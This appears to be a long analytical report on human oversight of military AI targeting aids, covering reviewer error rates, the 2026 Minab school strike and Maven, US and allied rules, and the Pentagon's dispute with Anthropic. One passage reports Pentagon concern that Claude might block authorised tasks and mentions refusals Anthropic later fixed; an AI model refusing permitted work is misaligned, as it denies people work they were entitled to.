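Training and doctrine therefore seem to influence which mistakes a crew makes, although this comparison covers only a few accidents, and the crews faced different threats at different times. *Machine Failing* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, tracking lost precision after long continuous operation. Specialists knew about the fault and had a software patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. Drills could not have taught the crew to correct the error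 because the crew did not know about it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that design largely determines the conditions for oversight before a system reaches its users, so the military should certify systems before awarding contracts. Certification could reveal a fault like Patriot's if testers ran the computer for as long as crews do in war, but a commander could not use it to predict how carefully a particular analyst will check alerts six months later.

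### One reviewer and 585 alerts

The detector in the earlier example raised 585 alerts, of which 90 were real targets and 495 were false. If a careful reviewer approves 95 per cent of the real targets and only 10 per cent of the false ones, the approved list contains about 86 real targets and 50 false ones. About 37 per cent of the list is wrong, even though the reviewer rejected nine out of ten false alerts.

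If growing trust in the software leads the reviewer to approve 30 per cent of false alerts instead of 10 per cent, the list has about 149 false targets, which make up 63 per cent of it. The reviewer still rejects most of the false alerts and may feel that the checking is going well.

| Check | Real targets approved | False targets approved | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 85% |
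| One careful reviewer | 86 | 50 | 37% |
| One reviewer who trusts the software too much | 86 | 149 | 63% |
| A careful reviewer, then another with the same images | 86 | 45 | 34% |
| A careful reviewer, then another with a separate source | 81 | 5 | 6% |

The table assumes that a second reviewer who sees the same images as the first catches only one in ten of the first reviewer's mistakes, since a misleading picture can fool them both. If the second reviewer has a separate source, such as an intercept, the table assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

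The odds that an approved alert is right follow a simple rule:

(real alerts ÷ false alerts) × (share of real alerts approved ÷ share of false alerts approved).

For the careful reviewer, the odds that an approved target is real are (90 ÷ 495) × (95 ÷ 10), or about 1.7 to 1. For 95 per cent of the approved list to be right, the odds must be 19 to 1, so a reviewer who approves 95 per cent of the real targets could approve only about 0.9 per cent of the false ones. The cadets followed wrong advice about nine times as often as that, though in a different task. With the detector's higher threshold, which left 60 real alerts and about 50 false ones, the reviewer could approve up to about 6 per cent of the false alerts and the list would still be 95 per cent right.

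### Time for each target

The pace of strikes is a misleading measure of how long officers spend checking each target, because staffs prepare many planned targets weeks before a war. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer approving them in turn without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, roughly four times the 20 seconds per name that an Israeli officer described.

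Suppose 50 analysts, each working ten hours a day, had spent 30 days preparing 900 of the targets. They could have spent nearly 17 hours on each. On the first day of the war, they could have spent five hours on each of the other 100. If the force then struck 330 new targets a day, roughly the reported rate over the next three days, the analysts would have had about an hour and a half per target for everything from identification to the estimate of civilian harm.

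Preparing folders early leaves time for careful work, but the facts may change before the folders are used. If one building in a hundred changed its use during the month, nine of the 900 folders would be wrong when the war began. Checking every folder against a recent image for ten minutes would take 150 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 15 analysts. This would add 1% to the 15,000 hours already spent, but it requires recent images and somebody to order the check. Accounts of the Minab strike suggest that such a check might have mattered there.

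The available time also sets a limit on the number of targets:

number of targets = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ minutes needed per target.

Twenty reviewers who work ten hours and spend 30 minutes on each target can check 400 targets in a day. If two reviewers must check every target, the number falls to 200. A commander who orders 1,000 a day from the same reviewers is also ordering shorter checks, even if the order doesn't mention them.

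### Remedies and the evidence for them

Checking the machine's output against independent sources has the best support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A panel that explains why the software chose a label may therefore reassure an analyst who should be checking other sources.

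A force can keep the time spent on independent checks manageable by reserving them for alerts that a reviewer has already approved. If another drone pass takes 15 minutes, checking all 585 alerts would take about 146 hours, but checking the 135 or so that a careful reviewer approved would take about 34. A force could also copy the aircraft test and have analysts identify an object before they see the software's label. This takes only seconds, although the researchers did not compare it with showing the advice first.

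The evidence for other remedies is much thinner. No published military trial seems to show that requiring a written reason for each approval reduces mistakes. A written reason could help if the analyst has to name something other than the software's score, such as a bridge section visible on the lorry. It would also give investigators a record. Under pressure, analysts may paste the same sentence into every form, so supervisors should look for repeated wording.

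Displaying the age of the data would show that the entry for the bridging company's barracks is four months old. The software could also block approval when the newest image is older than a limit the commander has set. The date has to show when somebody last checked what the building was for. If it only shows the last edit, an analyst who corrects a spelling mistake could make an old record look new.

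The calculations above had to assume how often reviewers approve false alerts. A supervisor can measure this by mixing known false alerts with real ones and counting how many the reviewer approves. Twenty planted alerts would be enough for a rough estimate. A reviewer who approves 30 per cent of false alerts would approve two or fewer of the 20 only about 4 per cent of the time, while one who approves 10 per cent would approve two on average. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. A military version would need a reliable way to remove the planted alerts before they could reach a target list.

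Calculations of the time available for each decision support limits on tempo, but the experimental evidence is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's test, people were about three percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the researchers cannot say how much of the effect came from time pressure. A limit is reasonable for planned strikes on buildings, where a day's delay often does little harm. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile cannot wait another half-hour, so it has to rely more on its training.

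### Pfaff's measures of fit

These remedies concern one decision at a time. Pfaff, a retired colonel at the US Army War College, wants to assess the whole arrangement of people, software and data. He argues that a record of accuracy is not enough when a model predicts an enemy's intentions or proposes a plan, because nobody can check the answer in advance. He would instead assess how well the people and machines together fit their environment, and he proposes 13 measures in three groups.

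| Group | Measures | What a staff at the river might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; detection of anomalies and trends; display of uncertainty; intelligibility | Does the map show where the brigade is now, how old each report is and how sure anyone can be? |
| Inference | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; value for guiding action | Does "the brigade will attack" explain the evidence better than "it is exercising"? |
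| Output and adaptability | Quality of output; response to feedback; capacity to reassess | After the brigade goes home, do the staff and the software revise their estimates? |

Pfaff has not tested the measures, and some are easier to score than others. For detecting anomalies he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of alerts that are right, with recall (R), the share of real targets found:

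F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

The F1 score combines precision, the share of alerts that are right, with recall, the share of targets found, and a perfect score is 1. The detector alone scores 0.26, because it finds 90 per cent of the targets but only 15 per cent of its alerts are right. The score rises to 0.73 with the careful reviewer, but only to 0.51 with the reviewer who trusts the software too much. A test of the software alone would not show this loss. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a commander may care far more about avoiding an attack on a farm lorry than about missing a military one.

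Several other measures depend on judgement. Human operators would score how plausible a hypothesis is, and they might favour the one the software suggested. Pfaff accepts that how useful a hypothesis is for guiding action depends on how much risk the commander will take, and that nobody can fully judge a decision before acting on it. He therefore wants staffs to score every cycle of planning and action and watch how the results change.

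Pfaff also wants "cognitive resonance", meaning that people can understand the system's hypotheses, trust them and act on them effectively. This could be hard to distinguish from automation bias, because a staff that accepted every recommendation would seem to be working smoothly with its software whether or not the software was right. He wants soldiers to question outputs and notice when a model no longer suits the situation, but his measures do not directly count how often they catch its errors. Evaluators could get that count by planting errors.

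## The Minab school strike of 28 February 2026, step by step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and the American targeting process did not catch the error.

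The Pentagon does not seem to have published its inquiry as of late November 2026, so the public account relies on satellite images, video and officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. Bloomberg published the fullest version in September, citing more than two dozen current and former US officials. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, retells it at length.

### A school on an old naval base

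Satellite images from 2013 show the building as part of an IRGC naval base, and by 2016 a partition separated the two, according to PolitiFact. Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls' school* describes the site by then as having no watchtowers, three public entrances and a sports field. Bloomberg dates the walls to around 2017 and mentions 2018 pictures of brightly painted structures and a football field. Either way, US analysts had about nine years before the strike to correct the record.

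The school could be found without satellites. The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data* cites archived copies of the school's official website, and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The site was still confusing. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school shared a block with buildings that the IRGC's navy used. The attack also hit a public health clinic that a wall had separated from the base only around 2024. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that the IRGC's commander-in-chief cut the ribbon when the clinic opened in 2025. An analyst who read about that ceremony could have taken it as proof that the IRGC still used the site.

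### The note of 2019 and the target database

American staffs develop targets from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. If an analyst notices a new wall in a photograph, MIDB will not include the wall unless someone enters it.

In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site but recorded them in a separate digital tool with no link to MIDB, and the database continued to describe the site as an IRGC facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relies on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the entry.

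Nobody has published the note. According to The Decoder's headline, it identified a school, but the article itself and The Free Press Journal mention only changes to the site. The difference matters because a note about new walls and entrances would have given a reviewer reason to look again, while one saying that the building was now a school should have taken the building off any list of targets.

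The analyst could have stopped the error by getting the change into MIDB, and so could any later reviewer with a recent picture. The published accounts don't say who those reviewers were, when they worked or what they looked at. A reviewer who only confirmed that the building was still standing would have found nothing wrong.

The DIA plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is supposed to automate much of the updating, but the replacement is years behind schedule. By 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. A DIA spokesperson did not directly address Bloomberg's questions about the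 flaws and the delay, and pointed to the thorough work of the agency's analysts.

MARS might have brought the 2019 note and the old label together, but a person or a rule would still have had to decide which to believe. Without that decision, a planner searching for naval facilities could still have found Minab.

Old records produce more errors as a target list grows. Suppose one military site in 200 changes to civilian use each year, and staff last checked every record seven years ago. About 3.4 per cent of the records would be wrong (1 − 0.995⁷), or 34 in a list of 1,000 targets. The true rate is unknown, but even a very low one would produce several such errors in an opening attack as large as that of 28 February.

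### The target list and the old pictures

The IRGC complex in Minab was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, say Central Command maintains this list and military lawyers scrutinise it. They say staff would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school.

It is less clear how the school building itself became an aimpoint. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, a Substack commentary, guesses that planners gave the whole base one record, marked several aimpoints on it, including the future school, and left them in a contingency plan for war with Iran. The commentary cites no official for this, but the guess would explain why a wall inside the compound might not have changed the record. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays a firmer finding from the New York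 Times that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated DIA data.

The New York Times also found that targeting officials used satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the pictures would date from about 2019, when the football field was already there and the analyst was writing the note. Perhaps the pictures were older than reported or too coarse to show the markings, or perhaps a close look would have revealed a school. For the clinic, the age of the pictures is a sufficient explanation, because the wall around it did not exist in 2019.

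Human reviewers normally check planned targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. If they see something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images in detail. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this here, and a reviewer with only the old picture and label would have had little reason to.

The intelligence agencies could also have checked the target through vetting, which is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder could not establish whether the command requested vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step on the first day of a campaign.

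Senior commanders may have had a more direct warning. CNN reported that, for the sake of "expediency", they ignored alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was out of date, and that its sources thought this led directly to the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* summarises the report. Commanders had the power to drop a doubtful target or hold it until someone checked it. It is unclear whether the warnings mentioned Minab or concerned the target list as a whole.

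### What staff expected of Maven

Maven Smart System processed the site along with many others and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence.

If the system was not checking for old records, the lack of a warning was no evidence that the records were current. In the list of 1,000 targets with 34 wrong records, a planner who believes that Maven catches nine in ten of them expects three or four to remain when no warning appears. If Maven is not checking, all 34 remain. This error of omission is hard to notice because the screen looks the same in both cases.

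Central Command could have prevented this misunderstanding by telling users what the software did not check. Users could have avoided it by checking the date of the newest image, if the screen displayed that date. No public account says whether it did.

There is no evidence that software picked out the school by itself. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and describes a false label that entered Maven and then passed through further human reviews. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude, an Anthropic language model that was part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Whether Minab was one of them is not public.

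### Approval and launch

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders then handled the target. Investigators found that they remained highly confident in the military label. As with the embassy in Belgrade, their agreement is weak evidence that the label was right if each person took it from the one before.

No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site. Central Command had lost most of its civilian harm team in the 2025 cuts, and the rules did not require a review. A review was probably the best late chance to catch the error, because a specialist would have been looking for civilians nearby instead of confirming that the site was a naval facility. Even without correcting the label, a specialist might have noticed the school next to the target and proposed attacking at night instead of at about 11:15 in the morning on a school day, when the missiles arrived.

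The crews who launched the missiles could do little to catch a mistake made in earlier work. A pilot or drone operator overhead might have seen children, but the Navy fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships and submarines far from the target, and the crews work from coordinates that somebody else has approved.

### How many missiles and how many dead

President Trump at first suggested that Iran or another country had fired the missile, and called the Tomahawk "very generic". But N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, told NPR that the United States was the only country in the conflict using Tomahawks. Eight experts who reviewed a video of the attack for The Washington Post thought it showed a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

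Bloomberg reports that two Tomahawks hit the school. Hindustan Times gives the same number, but also says a UN fact-finding mission's report examines "a Tomahawk cruise missile strike", which could mean one missile or one attack. If two hit the school and the video shows another hitting a different building, at least three hit the compound. No official count is public.

The totals for the dead vary more.

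| Source | Total dead | Children or pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva, March | Not given | 150 pupils |
| NPR, March | At least 165 | "Many" |
| Iranian authorities to the New York Times, March | At least 175 | Not given |
| Bloomberg, from September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Representative Thomas Massie, November | At least 156 | At least 120 pupils |

Massie, a Republican critic of the war, broke down his figure of 156 dead into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents who had come to collect their children, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic and a teacher's unborn child, according to *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, a report by the Iranian agency Mehr News. The total depends partly on whether the technician and the unborn child are counted. Some reports Massie cited put the dead at 170.

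Most of the later totals are lower than those from March, perhaps because officials and researchers had matched more names to bodies by then. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* attributes the count of "156 or higher" to Iranian authorities as well, even though they have an interest in a high figure. The safest summary is that the strike killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

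### How good the evidence is

The physical facts are much better established than what happened inside the headquarters.

| Part of the account | Where it comes from | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The school was separate from the base by about 2016 | Satellite images that several newsrooms examined | Strong |
| American Tomahawks hit it | Video, outside experts, a preliminary US assessment | Strong |
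| The target data was out of date | Officials who spoke to several news organisations | Fairly strong |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials close to the inquiry | Fairly strong |
| An analyst recorded changes in 2019 | Officials close to the inquiry | Moderate, with the wording unknown |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | Officials close to the inquiry | Moderate, with no numbers |
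| Commanders ignored warnings | CNN's sources | Weaker, with details missing |

The inside story has fewer independent sources than the number of articles suggests. The Free Press Journal, Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express all retell the same Bloomberg investigation. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times for the 2019 note but also mentions the DIA's reply to Bloomberg, so that article probably came from Bloomberg too. The New York Times, CNN and NPR did their own reporting, though some of their unnamed officials could be the same people.

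Anonymous sources can also have reasons to shift blame. An officer who approved the target might blame the database, and someone who maintained the database might blame the rush. But more than two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one or two, and the investigators could check their accounts against targeting records, communications and computer logs.

### Bad records, trusted software or a rushed war

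Commentators have offered competing explanations. Albergotti's sources blame human record-keeping. They say people failed to recognise changes in the pictures and either missed public information or failed to enter it in the target database, a mistake they think software would have been unlikely to make. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with the American strikes on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and on an aid worker's family in Kabul in 2021. The Kunduz strike came two years before Project Maven began, which is good evidence that American forces could misidentify buildings without it.

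Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He helped introduce the software and might be expected to defend it, but a shortage of trained targeteers would also explain why several reviews left the entry unchanged.

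Officials cited by Bloomberg accept that the records failed and also blame too much trust in Maven. Palantir rejects any blame. Its spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but said users can come to expect more than the contract promises.

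Palantir's reply and the officials' account can both be true. If finding old records was never Maven's job, it did not malfunction, and the staff who relied on it for that misunderstood the tool. Neither Palantir nor Central Command has said publicly who, in that case, let the misunderstanding continue.

Another explanation is the pace that political leaders ordered. The administration wanted an overwhelming air assault, and diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before it began, so staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets within days. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste is harder to justify for planned targets, especially when a country starts the war by choice. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment makes the wider criticism, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), that leaders have confused the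 speed and scale of strikes with victory.

The rush of the last week cannot have caused the false label. Nobody was rushing in 2019, when the note went into the wrong system, and the entry had already been wrong for years. The rush may well explain why nobody caught the error that week. But at ten minutes per target, fewer than 20 analysts could have compared every target with a recent picture in a single shift. A headquarters could have found that time even in a hurried week, if somebody had ordered the check and the pictures were available.

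The records failure is therefore the best-supported cause, and the pace and the trust in software help explain why it went uncaught. If CNN's account is right, excessive trust in Maven is less necessary as an explanation, because commanders dismissed warnings. That account also conflicts somewhat with the investigators' finding of high confidence throughout the chain. Both could be true if the warnings were general and the confidence was specific to Minab, but probably only the full report will settle this.

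### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies people may have missed. No test results are public. Such a function would still miss the 2019 note unless somebody connected the tool that held it to Maven. Comparing the label with new pictures or public maps would not require that connection. Some targeting experts have proposed an automatic check against services such as Google Maps, with people examining whatever looks wrong.

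Such a check could be worth using even if it raised many false alarms. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the sound ones in the earlier list of 1,000 targets, 34 of which had wrong records. Staff would have to examine about 128 targets, of which 31 would be real errors. At half an hour each, that would take 64 hours, or one long shift for seven people. The check would still miss three wrong records, and staff who assumed that unflagged targets were cleared would repeat the mistake that officials described at Central Command.

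### An inquiry without a published report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times. Within a week, the first two stages of the usual damage assessment supported that conclusion. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered an investigation led by a general from outside the command. Central Command received the findings in April.

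The DIA usually carries out the third stage of a damage assessment, which brings together all the intelligence on a strike. CNN reported that as of early July nobody had ordered one for the Minab strike. One source said it could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the DIA's third-stage work on the Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

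Central Command also let only a few officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. By O'Connor's figures, the campaign had hit 13,000 targets after a month, so staff were choosing thousands of further targets while the lessons of the first day were still under investigation or restricted to those officers.

Officials have given different accounts of whether the inquiry is finished. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) cites sources who said in October that the inquiry had been all but complete for several months, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. Hegseth said the same on 20 October, in an exchange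 that Rupar (2026) posted, and promised publication "when it's time".

Congress has tried to use the annual defence bill to obtain the Minab findings. A clause from Representative Sara Jacobs in the House committee's version would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel release of the findings, along with other civilian harm investigations. It would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over certain information, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (Stassis, 2026).

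The House clause's 30 days start only when the Pentagon declares the report complete, so the department could avoid the deadline indefinitely by calling the investigation "ongoing". The report would also go to a committee, which need not make it public. The Senate's travel restriction would put pressure on Hegseth without waiting for such a declaration. Negotiators were still working on the final bill on 28 November, according to Huber (2026), in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*, so neither clause was yet law.

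## Rules that require a human decision

Several people reviewed and approved the strike on the school at Minab, so it would have met a rule that required only a human decision. Governments have written many such rules, but most concern weapons that pick their own targets, and few deal with software that recommends a target to an officer.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

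The Pentagon's directive does not explain what "appropriate" means in either edition, as the Arms Control Association has noted. American diplomats have made the phrase central to their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank.

American officials defended the vague wording at UN talks in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A sailor defending a ship against a dozen incoming missiles cannot think about each one, while a planner choosing a barracks to strike may have a week. But wording that covers both cases gives an inspector little to measure.

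The rule also concerns a weapon's design more than how operators use it. A weapon complies if it allows an operator to exercise judgement, even if a tired operator approves everything. The Pentagon requires the services to certify that operators have trained to use their judgement, and anyone who authorises an attack must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and gives operators no right to refuse a target.

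Under the strictest rule, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships, bases or vehicles, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

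### Why most decision support falls outside

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. Maven Smart System does not fire weapons, so the Pentagon can treat it as outside the rule.

The boundary between weapons and decision-support software is unclear. The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if its software finds possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks the selected ones, as long as the operator chooses what to attack. Maven does much the same for a missile on a ship hundreds of kilometres away. The Pentagon's dictionary also defines a "weapon system" to include the related equipment a weapon needs to function. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter definitions,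 because people already use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably.

Bringing Maven under the directive would change less than either side might expect. Because a person approves each target, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and skip the review by three officials. It would still have to pass realistic tests, its operators would need certified training, and the relevant staff would have to be able to audit its data sources. The audit requirement might have helped at Minab, where planners relied on a record that nobody had corrected.

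Even so, the drafters were mainly worried about weapons that malfunction or escape control. They wanted to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. At Minab the missiles apparently flew where planners had sent them. Commanders meant to hit that building but not a school, so lawyers could argue about whether the definition covers the strike.

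The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do cover decision support. They require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for how they use AI, but again do not define "appropriate". *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, notes that Directive 3000.09 does not bind the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

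### The update due in September 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the January 2023 edition of the directive as the latest. On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new edition seems to have been public by late November. The White House also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may be secret.

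Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a move from cautious governance to fast adoption. The text supports that view, since it mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. Trump does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and he makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. But he does not repeat the directive's phrase about human judgement over force, so whoever rewrites the directive will decide whether to keep it.

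Trump also cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework with two rules for decision support. Agencies had to warn readers when circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output, and trained staff had to oversee any AI estimate of civilian harm before a strike. Unless agencies have kept such rules on their own, commanders can now be less sure of being told that a report is based solely on AI output.

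The Pentagon already requires rigorous tests of any AI inside a weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in reporting that the existing directive does not cover AI or specific ways to test it, but the claim is close to the truth for AI that only gives advice. Congress may set its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that senators have proposed some, though a panel's approval does not make them law.

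### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum telling the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned models, which do not reliably do what people want. Under such contracts, a supplier cannot hold the Pentagon to anything beyond the law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive, so a supplier who accepts the clause cannot rely on the directive to keep a person in charge.

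Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Its terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the supply chain. Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

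The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The worry is reasonable, because a supplier that can decide what the software does in the middle of an operation shares control over a decision for which only the commander answers. But the evidence for this danger was weaker than the argument. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The government's case then rested on the model's training, possible updates and some refusals that Anthropic had later fixed.

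Anthropic argued that openly enforcing a contract's terms is not sabotage and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also accused the government of punishing it for its public views on AI. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can end the contract, but this label also affects other companies that use the product.

Two courts reached different results under two statutes. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation because the law behind it concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The judge also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law that covers "any person" who may manipulate a product. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions but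 thought the case depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. Commentary in the National Law Review goes further, suggesting that a company could be labeled merely because it can push software updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. No agency seems to have tried this.

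On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards. The dates support their argument, since the announcement came four days before the formal finding, though the best-known signatories served Democratic presidents.

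Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The court does not seem to have decided by late November, so the label stands.

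The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had little bearing on decision support. The Pentagon could have accepted both of Anthropic's limits and still struck the school at Minab. Claude was reportedly still suggesting targets inside Maven on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. Anthropic's terms, as the court described them, barred "lethal autonomous warfare", which did not cover those targets because a person approved each one.

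### Britain, NATO, Israel and China

British policy is broader than Directive 3000.09. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises. It implements ethical principles that require the ministry to define how people control a system and to make sure that the relevant staff understand its output. Project teams must also assess the ethical risks. For a program that labels warehouses, a team would at least have to write down how an analyst can reject a label. But JSP 936 is an internal instruction, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament.

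NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. In them, members promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", in nearly the same words as the Pentagon's principles, and clear human responsibility. They also promise to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. That would help with a runaway drone but not with an outdated database entry, because the software displaying the entry is working normally. This limit matters in practice for NATO, which bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

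Israel does not seem to have published a directive comparable to the American one. Its army has explained its rules mainly in statements answering press reports about Gospel and Lavender. It says an analyst must examine each target independently. "Independently" is more specific than the American directive's "appropriate", since it rules out copying the software's answer. But the army has not stated how long an examination should take or what the analyst must look at, so outsiders cannot judge whether the officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name followed the rule.

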